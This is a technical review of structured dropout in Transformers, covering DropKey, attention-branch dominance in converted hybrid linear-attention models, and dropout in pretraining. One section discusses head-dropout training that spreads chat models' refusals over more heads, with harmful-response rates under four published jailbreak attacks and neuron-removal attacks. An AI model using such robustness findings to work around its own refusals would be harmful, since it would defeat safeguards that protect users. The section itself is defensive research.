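Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework* that DropKey and renormalized DropAttention always compute the same output from the same mask. Only the gradients can differ, and only if the code treats the sum of the remaining weights as a constant. In that case a dropped key still affects learning. In the example, the derivative of each surviving weight with respect to the dropped key's score would be −0.23, although changing that score could not change the output. They note that the original DropAttention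 paper overlooks the choice of whether to treat the sum as a constant.

### Drop rates that fall with depth

DropKey's other main component is a drop rate that falls linearly from the first layer to the last. Li and colleagues reason that early layers handle simple visual features, which the model can easily overfit, while later layers hold information about whole objects, which the model needs to keep. Stochastic depth does the opposite, dropping late layers most often.

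They compared three schedules in six image models at a drop rate of 0.3. The table shows average accuracy.

| Dataset and method | Rising with depth | Constant | Falling with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary dropout | 96.18 | 96.63 | 96.95 |
| CIFAR-10, DropKey | 96.47 | 96.92 | 97.37 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary dropout | 77.07 | 77.95 | 78.60 |
| CIFAR-100, DropKey | 77.55 | 78.50 | 79.47 |

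The falling rate beat the constant one in every model, on both datasets and with both methods. On CIFAR-100, the schedule mattered about as much as where dropout was applied, since ordinary dropout with a falling rate scored slightly higher than DropKey with a constant one.

If the falling rate starts at 0.3, it drops fewer keys in total than a constant rate of 0.3, which could explain part of its advantage. Rising and falling schedules with the same end points drop the same number of keys, so the 1.9-point gap between them on CIFAR-100 is better evidence that dropping keys early does less harm than dropping them late.

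*Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) derives a similar schedule from theory, for ordinary dropout of individual values. In a wide, untrained network, dropout reduces the number of layers through which two different inputs remain distinguishable. For a fixed total amount of dropout, concentrating it in a few layers preserves more information than spreading it out, and placing those layers near the input exposes more of the later network to the noise. In experiments, the gains were most consistent in plain feed-forward networks and smaller in Transformers.

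### Results on images

The table compares DropKey with ordinary attention dropout and with no attention dropout. The ImageNet figures are averages over six models, each at the better of two drop rates. Average precision measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well a model finds and labels objects. The last two rows come from a model that reconstructs the shape of a human body from a photograph.

| Task and measure | No dropout | Ordinary dropout | DropKey |
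|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classification (T2T-19), accuracy | 78.4 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet classification, accuracy | 82.95 | 82.95 | 83.24 |
| COCO object detection (DETR), average precision | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.9 |
| HICO-DET, detecting people's interactions with objects (QPIC), average precision | not reported | 30.02 | 30.87 |
| HUMBI body surface (METRO), error, lower is better | 57.8 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
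| HUMBI body joints (METRO), error, lower is better | 51.5 | 51.6 | 51.0 |

DropKey did best in every row, but it beat ordinary dropout by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet, and the detection and body-shape results have no repeated runs.

Part of the gain comes from an extra training stage. Because DropKey changes the average attention weights, attention at test time differs slightly from attention during training. Li and colleagues tried two remedies on CIFAR-100. Averaging the attention weights over 6,000 random masks at test time raised the accuracy of T2T-19 from 79.3% to 80.2%, but this takes far too much computation for normal use. Fine-tuning the model without DropKey for 50 more passes through the data instead raised it to 80.1%. The same fine-tuning hardly helped the models with ordinary dropout. DropKey led ordinary dropout by 0.4 and 0.8 points in the two models tested before fine-tuning,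 and by 0.8 and 1.5 points afterwards.

An independent comparison found almost no benefit. *Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) used DropKey and DropAttention as baselines for its own method and trained each model with five random seeds. All the models in the table use ordinary dropout in their feed-forward parts. The THUMOS14 task is to find actions in videos, and the GTZAN task is to name musical genres.

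| Dataset | No attention dropout | DropAttention | DropKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.14 ± 0.63 | 85.24 ± 0.75 | 85.45 ± 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.01 ± 1.13 | 58.01 ± 1.20 | 59.11 ± 1.23 |
| THUMOS14, Kinetics features | 64.53 ± 0.47 | 62.03 ± 0.26 | 64.58 ± 0.33 |
| THUMOS14, ActivityNet features | 55.62 ± 0.74 | 53.89 ± 0.46 | 55.87 ± 0.61 |
| GTZAN | 85.00 ± 0.86 | 84.84 ± 0.89 | 84.84 ± 0.89 |

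DropKey's results all differ from those without attention dropout by less than the variation between seeds. The models were small, with seven layers for the CIFAR images and two for the other tasks, and Agrawal and colleagues mention neither a falling drop rate nor a final fine-tuning stage. Their results suggest that moving dropout before the softmax does little by itself, but they do not rule out a gain from the full recipe in larger models.

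### Blocks and stripes of patches

Dropping contiguous regions helps convolutional image networks, as in DropBlock, and Li and colleagues tested whether dropping regions of patches also helps. One version of DropKey hid square blocks of neighbouring patches from a query, and another hid crosses made of horizontal and vertical stripes. They reduced the number of blocks or crosses to keep the overall share of hidden patches roughly the same.

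| Model, CIFAR-100 | Scattered patches | 3×3 blocks | 5×5 blocks | Stripes of width 1 | Stripes of width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T-14 with DropKey | 79.2 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| VOLO-d1 with DropKey | 79.2 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 77.1 |

Both shapes lowered accuracy, and larger ones lowered it more. Ordinary attention dropout showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that a Transformer can already draw on the whole image, so it needs less extra pressure to do so, and that hiding whole regions in the early layers may remove an object entirely. They tested only one drop rate, 0.3, and a lower rate might work better for blocks.

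Lin and colleagues expected that hiding runs of neighbouring words would help with text, because a phrase often forms one unit of meaning. Runs of two or three words were among the best settings on several tasks, but run length made no consistent difference in translation.

### Tests in language models

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested DropKey while fine-tuning language models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In RoBERTa-large, average performance on four language understanding tasks rose from 90.60 to 91.59 when they chose which keys to hide separately for each query, and to 91.69 when they hid whole columns. They conclude that hiding columns works best for language because words are clearer units of meaning than image patches. But the difference of 0.1 between the two methods is much smaller than the variation between runs, and two thirds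 of the total gain came from one small dataset, RTE. In GPT-2 Medium, DropKey raised BLEU on a text generation task from 68.50 to 68.78, which is also within the variation between runs. Their larger gains in LLaMA2-7B came from combining DropKey with another kind of dropout and an extra loss, so those results do not isolate DropKey's effect.

*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a stricter form of key dropping to train language models that predict several tokens at once. It sets the scores of random token positions to −∞ before the softmax and uses the same mask for all heads, so no query in the block being processed can attend to those tokens.

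Very heavy masking clearly harms performance. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, trained a language model of 31 million parameters with a new random mask in every forward pass, keeping 64 of 512 keys. When tested with all keys visible, the model had a perplexity of 78.2, compared with 37.3 for a model trained normally. Masking did flatten its attention, but the normally trained model placed about 91% of its attention on the top 64 keys and evidently needed that concentration. The masking rate of 87.5% is far above the 5 to 30% that Li and colleagues mostly used, so the result shows the risk of excessive masking but does not test DropKey itself.

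*AttentionDrop* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2025) multiplies some of each query's highest scores by zero. This does not hide the corresponding keys, and it can strengthen the attention peaks it is meant to suppress. Scores of 1.95, 0, 0 and 0 produce weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and setting the first score to zero gives all four keys a weight of 0.25. Subtracting 3 from every score leaves the original weights unchanged, but setting the first score to zero then raises its weight from 0.7 to 0.87. The paper still reports 28.9 BLEU on English–German translation, compared with 27.8 for ordinary dropout, each from a single run. It does not test left-to-right language models.

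### Fewer dominant tokens, not fewer dominant heads

Dropping keys hides tokens from attention but removes no heads, so idle heads still don't need to learn what a dominant head does. DropKey may even disrupt heads that normally contribute little because they attend to a token whose value vector is near zero. Hiding that token shifts their attention to tokens that do affect the output.

Lin and colleagues measured how the heads changed as they raised the drop rate and hid longer runs of words. Each head spread its attention more widely, and the heads' attention patterns became more alike. The researchers infer that the model no longer has to rely on a single head. But heads with similar patterns can still contribute very different amounts, and the researchers did not remove any heads to check.

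## Rebalancing a model that is already trained

Fine-tuning is a harder test for structured dropout than training from scratch, because one part of the model may already dominate when the dropping starts. Zhou and colleagues suspected this when DropHead improved pretrained BERT less than a model without pretraining. Two papers from 2025 describe dropping components during fine-tuning to correct an imbalance. Benfeghoul and colleagues drop one of two attention branches while converting a language model to a form of attention that needs less computation. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues drop heads while training chat models to refuse harmful requests.

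### Two kinds of attention in one layer

Ordinary attention is slow on long texts because it compares each token's query with the key of every earlier token. A text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons, and the model has to store every key and value.

Linear attention avoids both costs by changing how it computes the weights. Ordinary attention gives key k a weight proportional to exp(q · k / √d), where q is the query and d the length of the key. Linear attention uses φ(q) · φ(k) instead. Here φ is a feature map, a small function that turns a query or key into a list of positive numbers. The output for token t is then

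o_t = φ(q_t)ᵀ S_t / φ(q_t)ᵀ z_t, with S_t = Σ φ(k_i) v_iᵀ and z_t = Σ φ(k_i)

Both sums run over the tokens so far. The model adds each new token to S and z and can then discard its key and value, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text becomes.

Linear attention is less precise, though. If keys and values have 128 numbers each and φ outputs 256, S holds 256 × 128 = 32,768 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 128 tokens. A text of 10,000 tokens has to fit into that space. Also, no feature map of finite size reproduces the exponential exactly.

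Sliding-window attention instead keeps the softmax and reduces computation by letting each token attend only to the last few tokens. It is precise about nearby words, but within a layer no token has access to anything older.

A hybrid layer runs both branches and adds their outputs. In the experiments by Benfeghoul and colleagues, the window covers the last 64 tokens, the linear branch covers everything before them, and each output gets a weight of one half. They took this fixed mix from *Liger* (2025), an earlier conversion method, because a learned mix would let the model reduce a branch's weight.

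Developers can make such a hybrid from a trained Transformer with a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. *LoLCATs* (2024), the method that Benfeghoul and colleagues examine, used 40 million tokens to convert models of about a billion parameters. It first trains the feature map so that the hybrid layer's output matches the original layer's, then fine-tunes the model with LoRA's small added matrices.

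The window branch reuses the original model's queries, keys, values and softmax, so it handles nearby tokens well from the first step. The linear branch starts at a disadvantage because its feature map still has to be learned. The cause of the window branch's early lead is therefore clear, whereas researchers can only guess why some attention heads gain one.

### The window branch does most of the work

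Benfeghoul and colleagues switched off each branch in turn to see what it contributed. The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. Benfeghoul's team converted the first two models, and the third is a converted model that the LoLCATs team had published.

| Switched on | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Both branches | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
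| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| No attention | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

The converted Mistral model did as well without its linear branch as with it, and the linear branch alone did barely better than no attention at all. Linear attention therefore did not account for the hybrid's score. Anyone who assumed it did might have expected the model to handle long texts that it could not.

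The linear-only row is weaker evidence against the linear branch than it appears, because during conversion the branch covered only tokens more than 64 places back, and on its own it also has to cover the nearby ones. The window-only row is better evidence, and it shows that Llama-3 makes some use of the linear branch. Removing the branch lowered the average score by 1.5 points, mostly because accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell from 71.6% to 65.1%. In the published Llama-3.1 model, opposite effects on different tests offset each other in the average. The linear branch raised the MMLU score by 3.3 points but lowered the score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by 4.0.

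Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the imbalance to the first stage of conversion. They trained the same feature map on Mistral with three goals, then tested the linear branch alone before any fine-tuning.

| Goal of the first stage | Mistral-7B, linear only | Llama-3-8B, linear only |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches together match the original output | 35.41 | 33.86 |
| The linear branch alone matches the original output | 47.23 | 38.22 |
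| The linear branch alone matches the original attention weights | 46.94 | 34.59 |
| No attention | 34.40 | 34.17 |

When the branches shared a training goal, the window branch could meet most of it, and the linear branch learned almost nothing it could use alone. With its own goal, and without any random dropping, the linear branch learned a good deal in Mistral, though much less in Llama-3.

*Lizard* (2025), another conversion method, calls this problem "Local Attention Dominance". If the window is too large, its gradients dominate training, and the recurrent module (Lizard's equivalent of the linear branch) does not learn to summarize older text.

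### Three ways to keep the linear branch in use

Benfeghoul and colleagues propose three remedies, which all rely on training the linear branch alone first or weakening the window branch while the two train together.

The simplest remedy is to train the linear branch to reproduce the original attention weights, then add the window branch at test time. Because the branches never train together, training can't shift one branch's function to the other.

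HedgeCATs begins the same way but then fine-tunes both branches together with LoRA. Benfeghoul and colleagues advise stopping early, because longer training makes the model rely on the window branch again.

Scheduled Sliding-window Dropout, or SSD, randomly switches off the window branch during this fine-tuning. In its main version, the window branch is off 90% of the time in the first epoch, 75% in the second and 50% from the third onwards. An epoch is about 25 million tokens. The linear branch always stays on, so the method drops only the component already known to dominate. HeadMask's targeted version does something similar with heads, but must recompute their importance for every batch. Unlike in DropHead, the drop rate in SSD never reaches zero, so the window branch is still off half the time when training ends.

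The SSD paper does not give a rescaling rule or specify whether each layer gets a separate draw, so anyone reproducing the method has to settle these details. It also leaves open whether the linear branch covers the most recent tokens while the window is off. If the branch does not cover them, a layer without its window has no access to the last few dozen words, which are usually the most useful for predicting the next one.

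Benfeghoul and colleagues tried three schedules. The scores below are averages after five epochs, first with both branches and then with the window branch alone.

| Rate of dropping the window | Window length in training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 75%, then 50% | 32 | 66.30, 64.04 | 68.58, 64.65 |
| 50% throughout | 16 | 64.97, 63.66 | 68.45, 64.52 |
| 50% throughout | 4, 8, 16, 32, then 64 | 61.42, 60.49 | 67.45, 64.03 |

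The falling rate did best, but it was used with a longer window than the constant rate in the second row, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule. On Llama-3, those two versions differ by only 0.13 points. The growing window was a poor choice for Mistral, whose score was 64.03 after one epoch and kept falling as the window widened.

### Does the linear branch contribute more after dropping?

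Mistral scored 2.3 points lower with the window branch alone than with both branches. Benfeghoul and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that SSD produces a balanced hybrid. The linear branch could have become useful, but the gap could also appear because training weakened the window branch, which was missing most of the time.

The appendix gives the same two scores before any fine-tuning, which allows a check. The table compares these scores with those of the main version of SSD and of HedgeCATs, which trains both branches without dropping. SSD appears to start from the same first stage as the other two.

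| Fine-tuning | Mistral-7B: both, window only, gap | Llama-3-8B: both, window only, gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.02, 61.66, 4.36 | 67.91, 61.83, 6.08 |
| HedgeCATs, 1 epoch | 65.85, 65.09, 0.76 | 68.99, 66.02, 2.97 |
| HedgeCATs, 5 epochs | 65.34, 64.90, 0.44 | 68.09, 66.37, 1.72 |
| SSD, 1 epoch | 66.15, 62.39, 3.76 | 68.12, 62.65, 5.47 |
| SSD, 5 epochs | 66.30, 64.04, 2.26 | 68.58, 64.65, 3.93 |

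With SSD, the window branch alone scored higher after five epochs than it had before fine-tuning. The gap was widest before fine-tuning and narrowed with every epoch as the model relied increasingly on the window branch, though this shift was slower than under HedgeCATs. After five epochs, SSD had kept about half of the original gap in Mistral and two thirds in Llama-3, while HedgeCATs had kept a tenth in Mistral and a little over a quarter in Llama-3.

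On this evidence, SSD delays a takeover. The experiments did not test whether it can reverse one, because they did not apply it to a model in which the window branch had already taken over.

Random dropping may not fully explain the delay either. SSD also trained with a window of 32 tokens, whereas HedgeCATs presumably used the standard 64. A shorter window leaves more of the text to the linear branch at every step, even if the window is never dropped. A run with a 32-token window and no dropping would separate the two effects.

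The scores on single tests show where the gap comes from.

| Mistral-7B after five epochs of SSD | Original model | Both branches | Window only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74.60 | 71.06 | 61.45 |
| MMLU | 53.51 | 45.04 | 41.97 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 52.22 | 53.58 | 53.24 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.01 | 79.55 | 79.25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 79.27 | 78.62 | 78.40 |
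| WinoGrande | 69.93 | 69.93 | 69.93 |

Almost all of the gap comes from HellaSwag and MMLU. The linear branch made no difference on WinoGrande, and the same is true of every model that Benfeghoul and colleagues converted with one of their three remedies. This is probably because WinoGrande's sentences are shorter than 64 tokens, so the window covers the whole text and leaves nothing for the linear branch to process. Before fine-tuning, the hybrids' WinoGrande scores were identical to those of their original models. An average that includes such tests is a poor measure of how well a model uses linear attention.

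The exact match also suggests that the window branch has full weight on short texts, even though the paper describes a fixed half-and-half mix. Halving the attention outputs would very likely have changed the scores. It is less clear whether the window branch also has full weight on longer texts when the linear branch is off. Benfeghoul and colleagues say they set the linear branch's outputs to zero, and they mention no rescaling. If the window branch's output stayed at half its usual size, some of the loss on HellaSwag would come from the wrong scale rather than missing information.

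They also express each score as a share of the original model's, which makes the conversions look better than they are. Mistral after SSD recovers 97% of the original score, but it recovers 50% even with no attention, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, the hybrid's margin above chance is only 70% of the original model's.

The most direct test of whether SSD improved the linear branch would be to run that branch alone, but the appendix has no such result. The nearest substitute is a test in which the linear branch reads all earlier tokens, including those the window branch already covers. This overlap hurts both models, but it should hurt less if the linear branch is good. Llama-3's average with the overlap rose from 51.4 before fine-tuning to 59.0 after five epochs of SSD, which suggests that its linear branch improved, although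 the window branch may also have adapted. Mistral's average hardly changed, going from 63.3 to 63.1.

### Comparing the remedies

SSD scored highest on Mistral (66.30), and HedgeCATs after one epoch scored highest on Llama-3 (68.99). The best versions of the three remedies score within about a point of each other, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so their order could easily change if the experiments were repeated.

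Adding the window at test time works best for keeping the linear branch in use. It has the widest gap in both models and needs no fine-tuning. Five epochs of SSD gave higher accuracy than this method, by 0.3 points in Mistral and 0.7 in Llama-3, but the models relied somewhat less on the linear branch.

Benfeghoul and colleagues conclude that the hybrids trained with LoLCATs "consistently underperform" all of their own methods, and that using linear attention therefore improves accuracy. Their tables do not support this. The published LoLCATs version of Llama-3.1 scored 71.08, while their own best conversion of that model scored 68.78. The published model was trained differently, so the comparison is not fair, but it does not favour the new methods. On Mistral, the SSD version with a growing window scored four points below LoLCATs.

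Other designs try to avoid the competition between the branches. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) starts from the same observation, that models learn local patterns faster and that these can then dominate learning. It gives the window branch and the two long-range branches separate keys and values, so that gradients from local patterns do not change the keys the other branches use. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance scores to choose which whole layers to convert to linear attention, and leaves the others with softmax attention. A converted layer then has no window branch that the model could use in place of linear attention.

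Some hybrids rely on both of their parts. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 18 linear attention layers and 6 full attention layers. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 48.9% to 25.0% with the linear layers switched off and to 21.4% with the full ones switched off, both close to guessing. The test is crude, since disabling a whole class of layers at once would damage most networks, but the model clearly needs both kinds. In *Lizard*, a converted Llama-3-8B scored 39.7 on MMLU without its window branch and 42.2 without its recurrent module, compared with 61.4 for a version with both parts and all its weights fine-tuned. That test put five worked examples before each question, so its prompts were far longer than most of those Benfeghoul and colleagues used.

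### Shortening the window at random

Long texts are the main reason to use linear attention, but *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* notes that converted hybrids tend to do poorly on them. Benfeghoul and colleagues did not test their models on long texts. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) did, using a method close to SSD. They trained their hybrids from scratch, so their work concerns preventing dominance rather than undoing it, but it includes the controls that the SSD experiments lack.

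Cabannes and colleagues' model alternates layers of sliding-window attention with layers of xLSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size memory much as linear attention does. They first trained versions with 1.4 billion parameters and fixed windows of 128 to 2,048 tokens. The longest window gave the best perplexity but the worst recall of facts hidden in long texts, with average accuracy 16 points below that of the shortest window. They explain that a 2,048-token window covers most of what the model needs during training, so training rarely requires the xLSTM layers to recall anything older.

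However, a short window lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks, so they chose a window of 128 or 2,048 tokens at random for each batch, with equal probability. For the last tenth of training, they used only the long window. The table compares this method with the two fixed windows. LongBench, LongBench2 and Babilong are collections of tasks on long texts, and higher scores are better except for perplexity.

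| Measure | Always 128 | Always 2,048 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on code | 2.551 | 2.523 | 2.502 |
| Average of 12 short tests | 39.81 | 40.88 | 40.81 |
| LongBench | 10.67 | 11.14 | 11.79 |
| LongBench2 | 22.99 | 22.65 | 27.26 |
| Babilong | 4.68 | 7.29 | 9.35 |

The randomly trained model also found hidden facts about as well as the model with the short window. A seven-billion-parameter version trained with the short window in three quarters of the batches gave similar results.

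The fixed-window runs show that a short window alone is enough to make the memory layers learn. Switching the window length at random also keeps the model able to use a long window. This makes it more plausible that part of SSD's effect came from its shorter window.

The benefit depends on the kind of memory layer. When Cabannes and colleagues replaced xLSTM with Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, random windows still helped with one type of hidden-fact search (40.9% against 28.8% with the fixed long window). But the fixed long window did better on LongBench (11.42 against 9.94) and Babilong (8.95 against 7.21).

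### Dropping heads to spread refusals

Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that refusals in four chat models depended on a small set of attention heads. They argued that this makes refusals fragile, and set out to make them depend on more heads. The idea extends *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which found a similar weakness in the first few tokens of a model's answer and suggested that safety training could be shallow in other ways too.

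Their method, attention head dropout, drops heads at random in every layer, with the usual rescaling. The training loss has two parts:

L = 0.2 · E_harmful[−log π₀.₅(y | x)] + 0.8 · E_benign[−log π₀(y | x)]

Here π_p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x while it drops heads at rate p, and E is an average over one set of requests. The first part uses 256 harmful instructions and drops half of the heads. The second uses harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and drops none.

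The target answers in both parts come from the model before the training. The model is trained to give its usual response to harmful requests, normally a refusal, with half of its heads missing. It is also trained to give its usual answers to harmless requests with all heads present, to protect its general abilities.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues chose a dropout rate of 0.5, far above DropHead's 0.1 or 0.2, because refusals in these models were already concentrated in a few heads. At this rate, all ten heads in any given set stay active in only about one training step in a thousand, so the model cannot keep its loss low by relying on the same ten heads.

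They then ran four published attacks designed to make a model answer harmful requests, and used a separate safety model to judge the answers. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of harmful responses across the attacks.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38 to 100% | 0 to 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74 to 100% | 0 to 1.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 81 to 100% | 0 to 2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 75 to 100% | 0.7 to 21% |

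The exception is Qwen-2, which still gave harmful responses to 21% of requests under one attack, down from 100%, and 8% under another, down from 75%.

The models seem to have become safer without refusing harmless requests much more often or losing much of their ability to answer. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the average score fell by 0.1 points (Qwen-2) to 0.5 points (Llama-2). The largest drop on a single test was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on ARC. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals fell slightly in three models and rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama-2.

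Removing heads from the retrained models raised the share of harmful responses much more slowly than it did before retraining. Huang, Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that refusals now draw on many heads. The result does show that refusals survive the loss of the heads that matter most. But heads were also removed during the retraining, so the models may have learned backups that take over when those heads are missing. Tests that remove heads cannot easily distinguish such backups from many heads contributing to refusals in normal use.

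### The missing control

The paper compares the retrained models only with the original ones. The retrained models were trained with heads dropped, but they also had ten more passes of training on their refusals, and the extra training alone could make a model refuse more firmly. Attributing the gain to dropping heads would require a comparison with a model trained on the same data, for just as long, with a drop rate of zero.

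Huang, Zhang and colleagues seem to have come close to running it. They report in a footnote that rates of 0.1 and 0.3 can cause overfitting and a notable loss of general ability. This suggests that heavy dropping helped, perhaps by making 256 examples harder to memorize. But the footnote gives no figures and does not mention how those models performed under attack.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether the small losses in general ability come from head dropout or from the limited set of harmless examples. A run without dropout would have let them tell here too.

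A later defence that works on single neurons shows how much such a control can change the conclusions. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on refusals with the neurons most important for refusing switched off and ordinary dropout applied to the rest at a rate of 0.15. They then measured how often Qwen2.5-7B answered 313 harmful requests after an attack on its neurons.

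| Version of the model | Harmful answers out of 313 |
|---|---|
| Original | 279 |
| Plain fine-tuning, or with only one of the two methods | 21 to 38 |
| Fine-tuning with both methods | 9 |

Plain fine-tuning prevented at least 241 (89%) of the 270 harmful answers that the full method prevented. Switching neurons off and dropping others still made a worthwhile difference, but without the plain fine-tuning result in the middle row, readers would have credited them with the whole improvement. The share could be quite different for attention heads, since the components, training data and attacks all differ. Still, the result is a good reason to expect that some of the improvement from head dropout came from the extra training.

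Xie, Shi and colleagues also tested more directly whether the refusals had spread. They removed the neurons that mattered most, then identified and removed the most important of those that remained. The model still refused after two such rounds, so it had more than one set of backup neurons. Spreading refusals over many neurons gave little protection against a different kind of attack, under which the same model gave 289 harmful answers out of 313, compared with 299 for the original.

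*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) switches off the neurons that currently matter most for refusing, rather than choosing neurons at random. It trains the model to refuse without them and regularly updates the list as other neurons take over. It also trains the model to refuse with every neuron present, which head dropout does not do. Since users run the model with all its parts in place, this keeps the training closer to actual use.

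## Large-scale pretraining and the alternatives to dropout

Most of the gains from structured dropout came from models that trained on the same data many times. Developers of large language models usually have so much text that the model sees most of it only once, so it has little chance to overfit and they no longer need to drop components to prevent that. Dropping components could still help keep a few of them from dominating, because heads and layers become unequal in these models too. But developers can also work towards this without removing anything, by adding a term to the training loss or changing how attention works.

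### Ordinary dropout in a single pass

BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used dropout at a rate of 0.1 in pretraining, while the report on Meta's first LLaMA model mentions none. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether it is better to leave dropout out. They pretrained BERT on ten billion tokens of web text at rates of 0 and 0.1. They also trained two open Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at rates of 0 and 0.3.

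Without dropout, all the models predicted text better. The Pythia models also distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better, and BERT answered questions more accurately after fine-tuning. On MNLI, the inference task, the improvement was marginal. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3, averaged over three runs.

The experiments differed from large pretraining runs in batch size as well as model size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on four sequences, or about 8,000 tokens, per update, whereas large runs often use millions of tokens. The results are still good evidence that ordinary dropout helps little in a single pass over the data, but the experiments did not test dropping whole heads or layers.

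Liu, Bauer and Manning also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method succeeded more often on models trained without dropout, but a second showed no clear difference. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit misses some of them. The squared-error penalty favours this kind of redundancy.

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already proposed a compromise for when data is scarce, with no dropout in the first pass and a higher rate with each repetition.

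### Layer dropping in a single pass

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested dropping whole layers on text that the model saw at most once. They gave each method the same training time on the same reference hardware, so a model that skipped layers could take more steps. The drop rate rose during training and from the first layer to the last. The table shows averages over three runs. Super-NaturalInstructions tests how well a model follows written task descriptions.

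| Training time | BERT on GLUE: ordinary, layer dropping | T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions: ordinary, layer dropping |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.1, 76.8 | 34.2, 31.5 |
| 12 hours | 77.8, 78.1 | 38.3, 34.4 |
| 24 hours | 78.3, 78.6 | 39.5, 38.0 |

The differences for BERT were within the variation between runs, but layer dropping was clearly worse for T5. It also gave a higher pretraining loss in both models.

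The researchers who proposed this method of layer dropping reported good results, but they had made 186 passes over their training data. Kaddour and colleagues therefore shrank their own dataset so that training made about 180 passes over it. The ordinary model then overfitted, while the validation loss of the model trained with layer dropping did not rise. This is the most direct evidence that the benefit of dropping components can depend on repeated data.

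The schedule may also explain part of the poor result, because rates that rose during training did worst in the comparison by Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues. Their schedule with falling rates saved 10% of the computation in a model with 906 million parameters and raised the loss by only 0.002.

A rough estimate suggests that layer dropping can be a useful way to save computation in a single pass over the data. In their models without dropping, going from 503 to 906 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.157. This took about 3.2 times the computation, if both models had the same number of training tokens per parameter. At that rate, cutting the same 10% of computation without dropping layers should raise the loss by about 0.014, or seven times as much as dropping layers did. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues also report that the average drop rate in training predicts how well a model works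 when layers are skipped later. Skipping layers can make text generation up to 1.5 times as fast.

### The costs of removing components

A component that is dropped from a training step gets no gradient from that step. This hardly matters when training makes many passes over the data. With a drop probability of 0.2, the chance that a head is dropped for a given sentence in all of ten passes is about one in ten million. If training makes only one pass, the head never gets a gradient from about a fifth of the text.

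Dropout also trains the model with less capacity than it will have at test time. This can help a model that would otherwise memorize its data, but a model on its first pass through a huge dataset is limited by how much it can learn, so reducing its capacity only makes it learn less.

Only some methods make up for this by saving time. Layer dropping does, but head dropping saves almost no time. Kaddour and colleagues point out that reducing the number of operations may not shorten training by the same proportion, because counting operations ignores memory access and parallel work.

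So head dropping is worth using in large-scale pretraining only if it makes the full model better. It could do that by preventing some heads from dominating, but other methods are designed to prevent this while keeping every head in training, which avoids these drawbacks.

### How an attention sink switches off a head

A head that finds nothing relevant can put most of its attention on a sink, usually the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues describe this as a hidden gate. If a head gives weight a₀ to the first token, and that token's value is zero, its output is

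Σ aⱼvⱼ = (1 − a₀) Σ ãⱼvⱼ

Both sums run over the other tokens, and ãⱼ = aⱼ/(1 − a₀) are their attention weights rescaled to sum to one. The second sum is what the head would output without a sink. It is multiplied by 1 − a₀, so a head that puts 95% of its attention on the first token produces a twentieth of that output.

The factor can also be written with the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

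1 − a₀ = σ(log Σ exp(sⱼ) − s₀)

Here s₀ is the first token's score before the softmax and sⱼ are the scores of the others. If the first token has a score of 7 and 100 other tokens have a score of 0, the gate is about 0.08. The scores depend on the query, so a head can be off for one token and on for the next.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the first token's value is unimportant by setting it to zero in two Qwen3 models. Average accuracy did not change when they did this only in heads with more than 75% of their attention on that token. They also call the effect of zeroing it in all heads negligible, but in the 8-billion-parameter model this lowered the average from 70.4 to 64.1 and MMLU from 75.4 to 50.3. The gate therefore describes heads with a strong sink well, but not every head.

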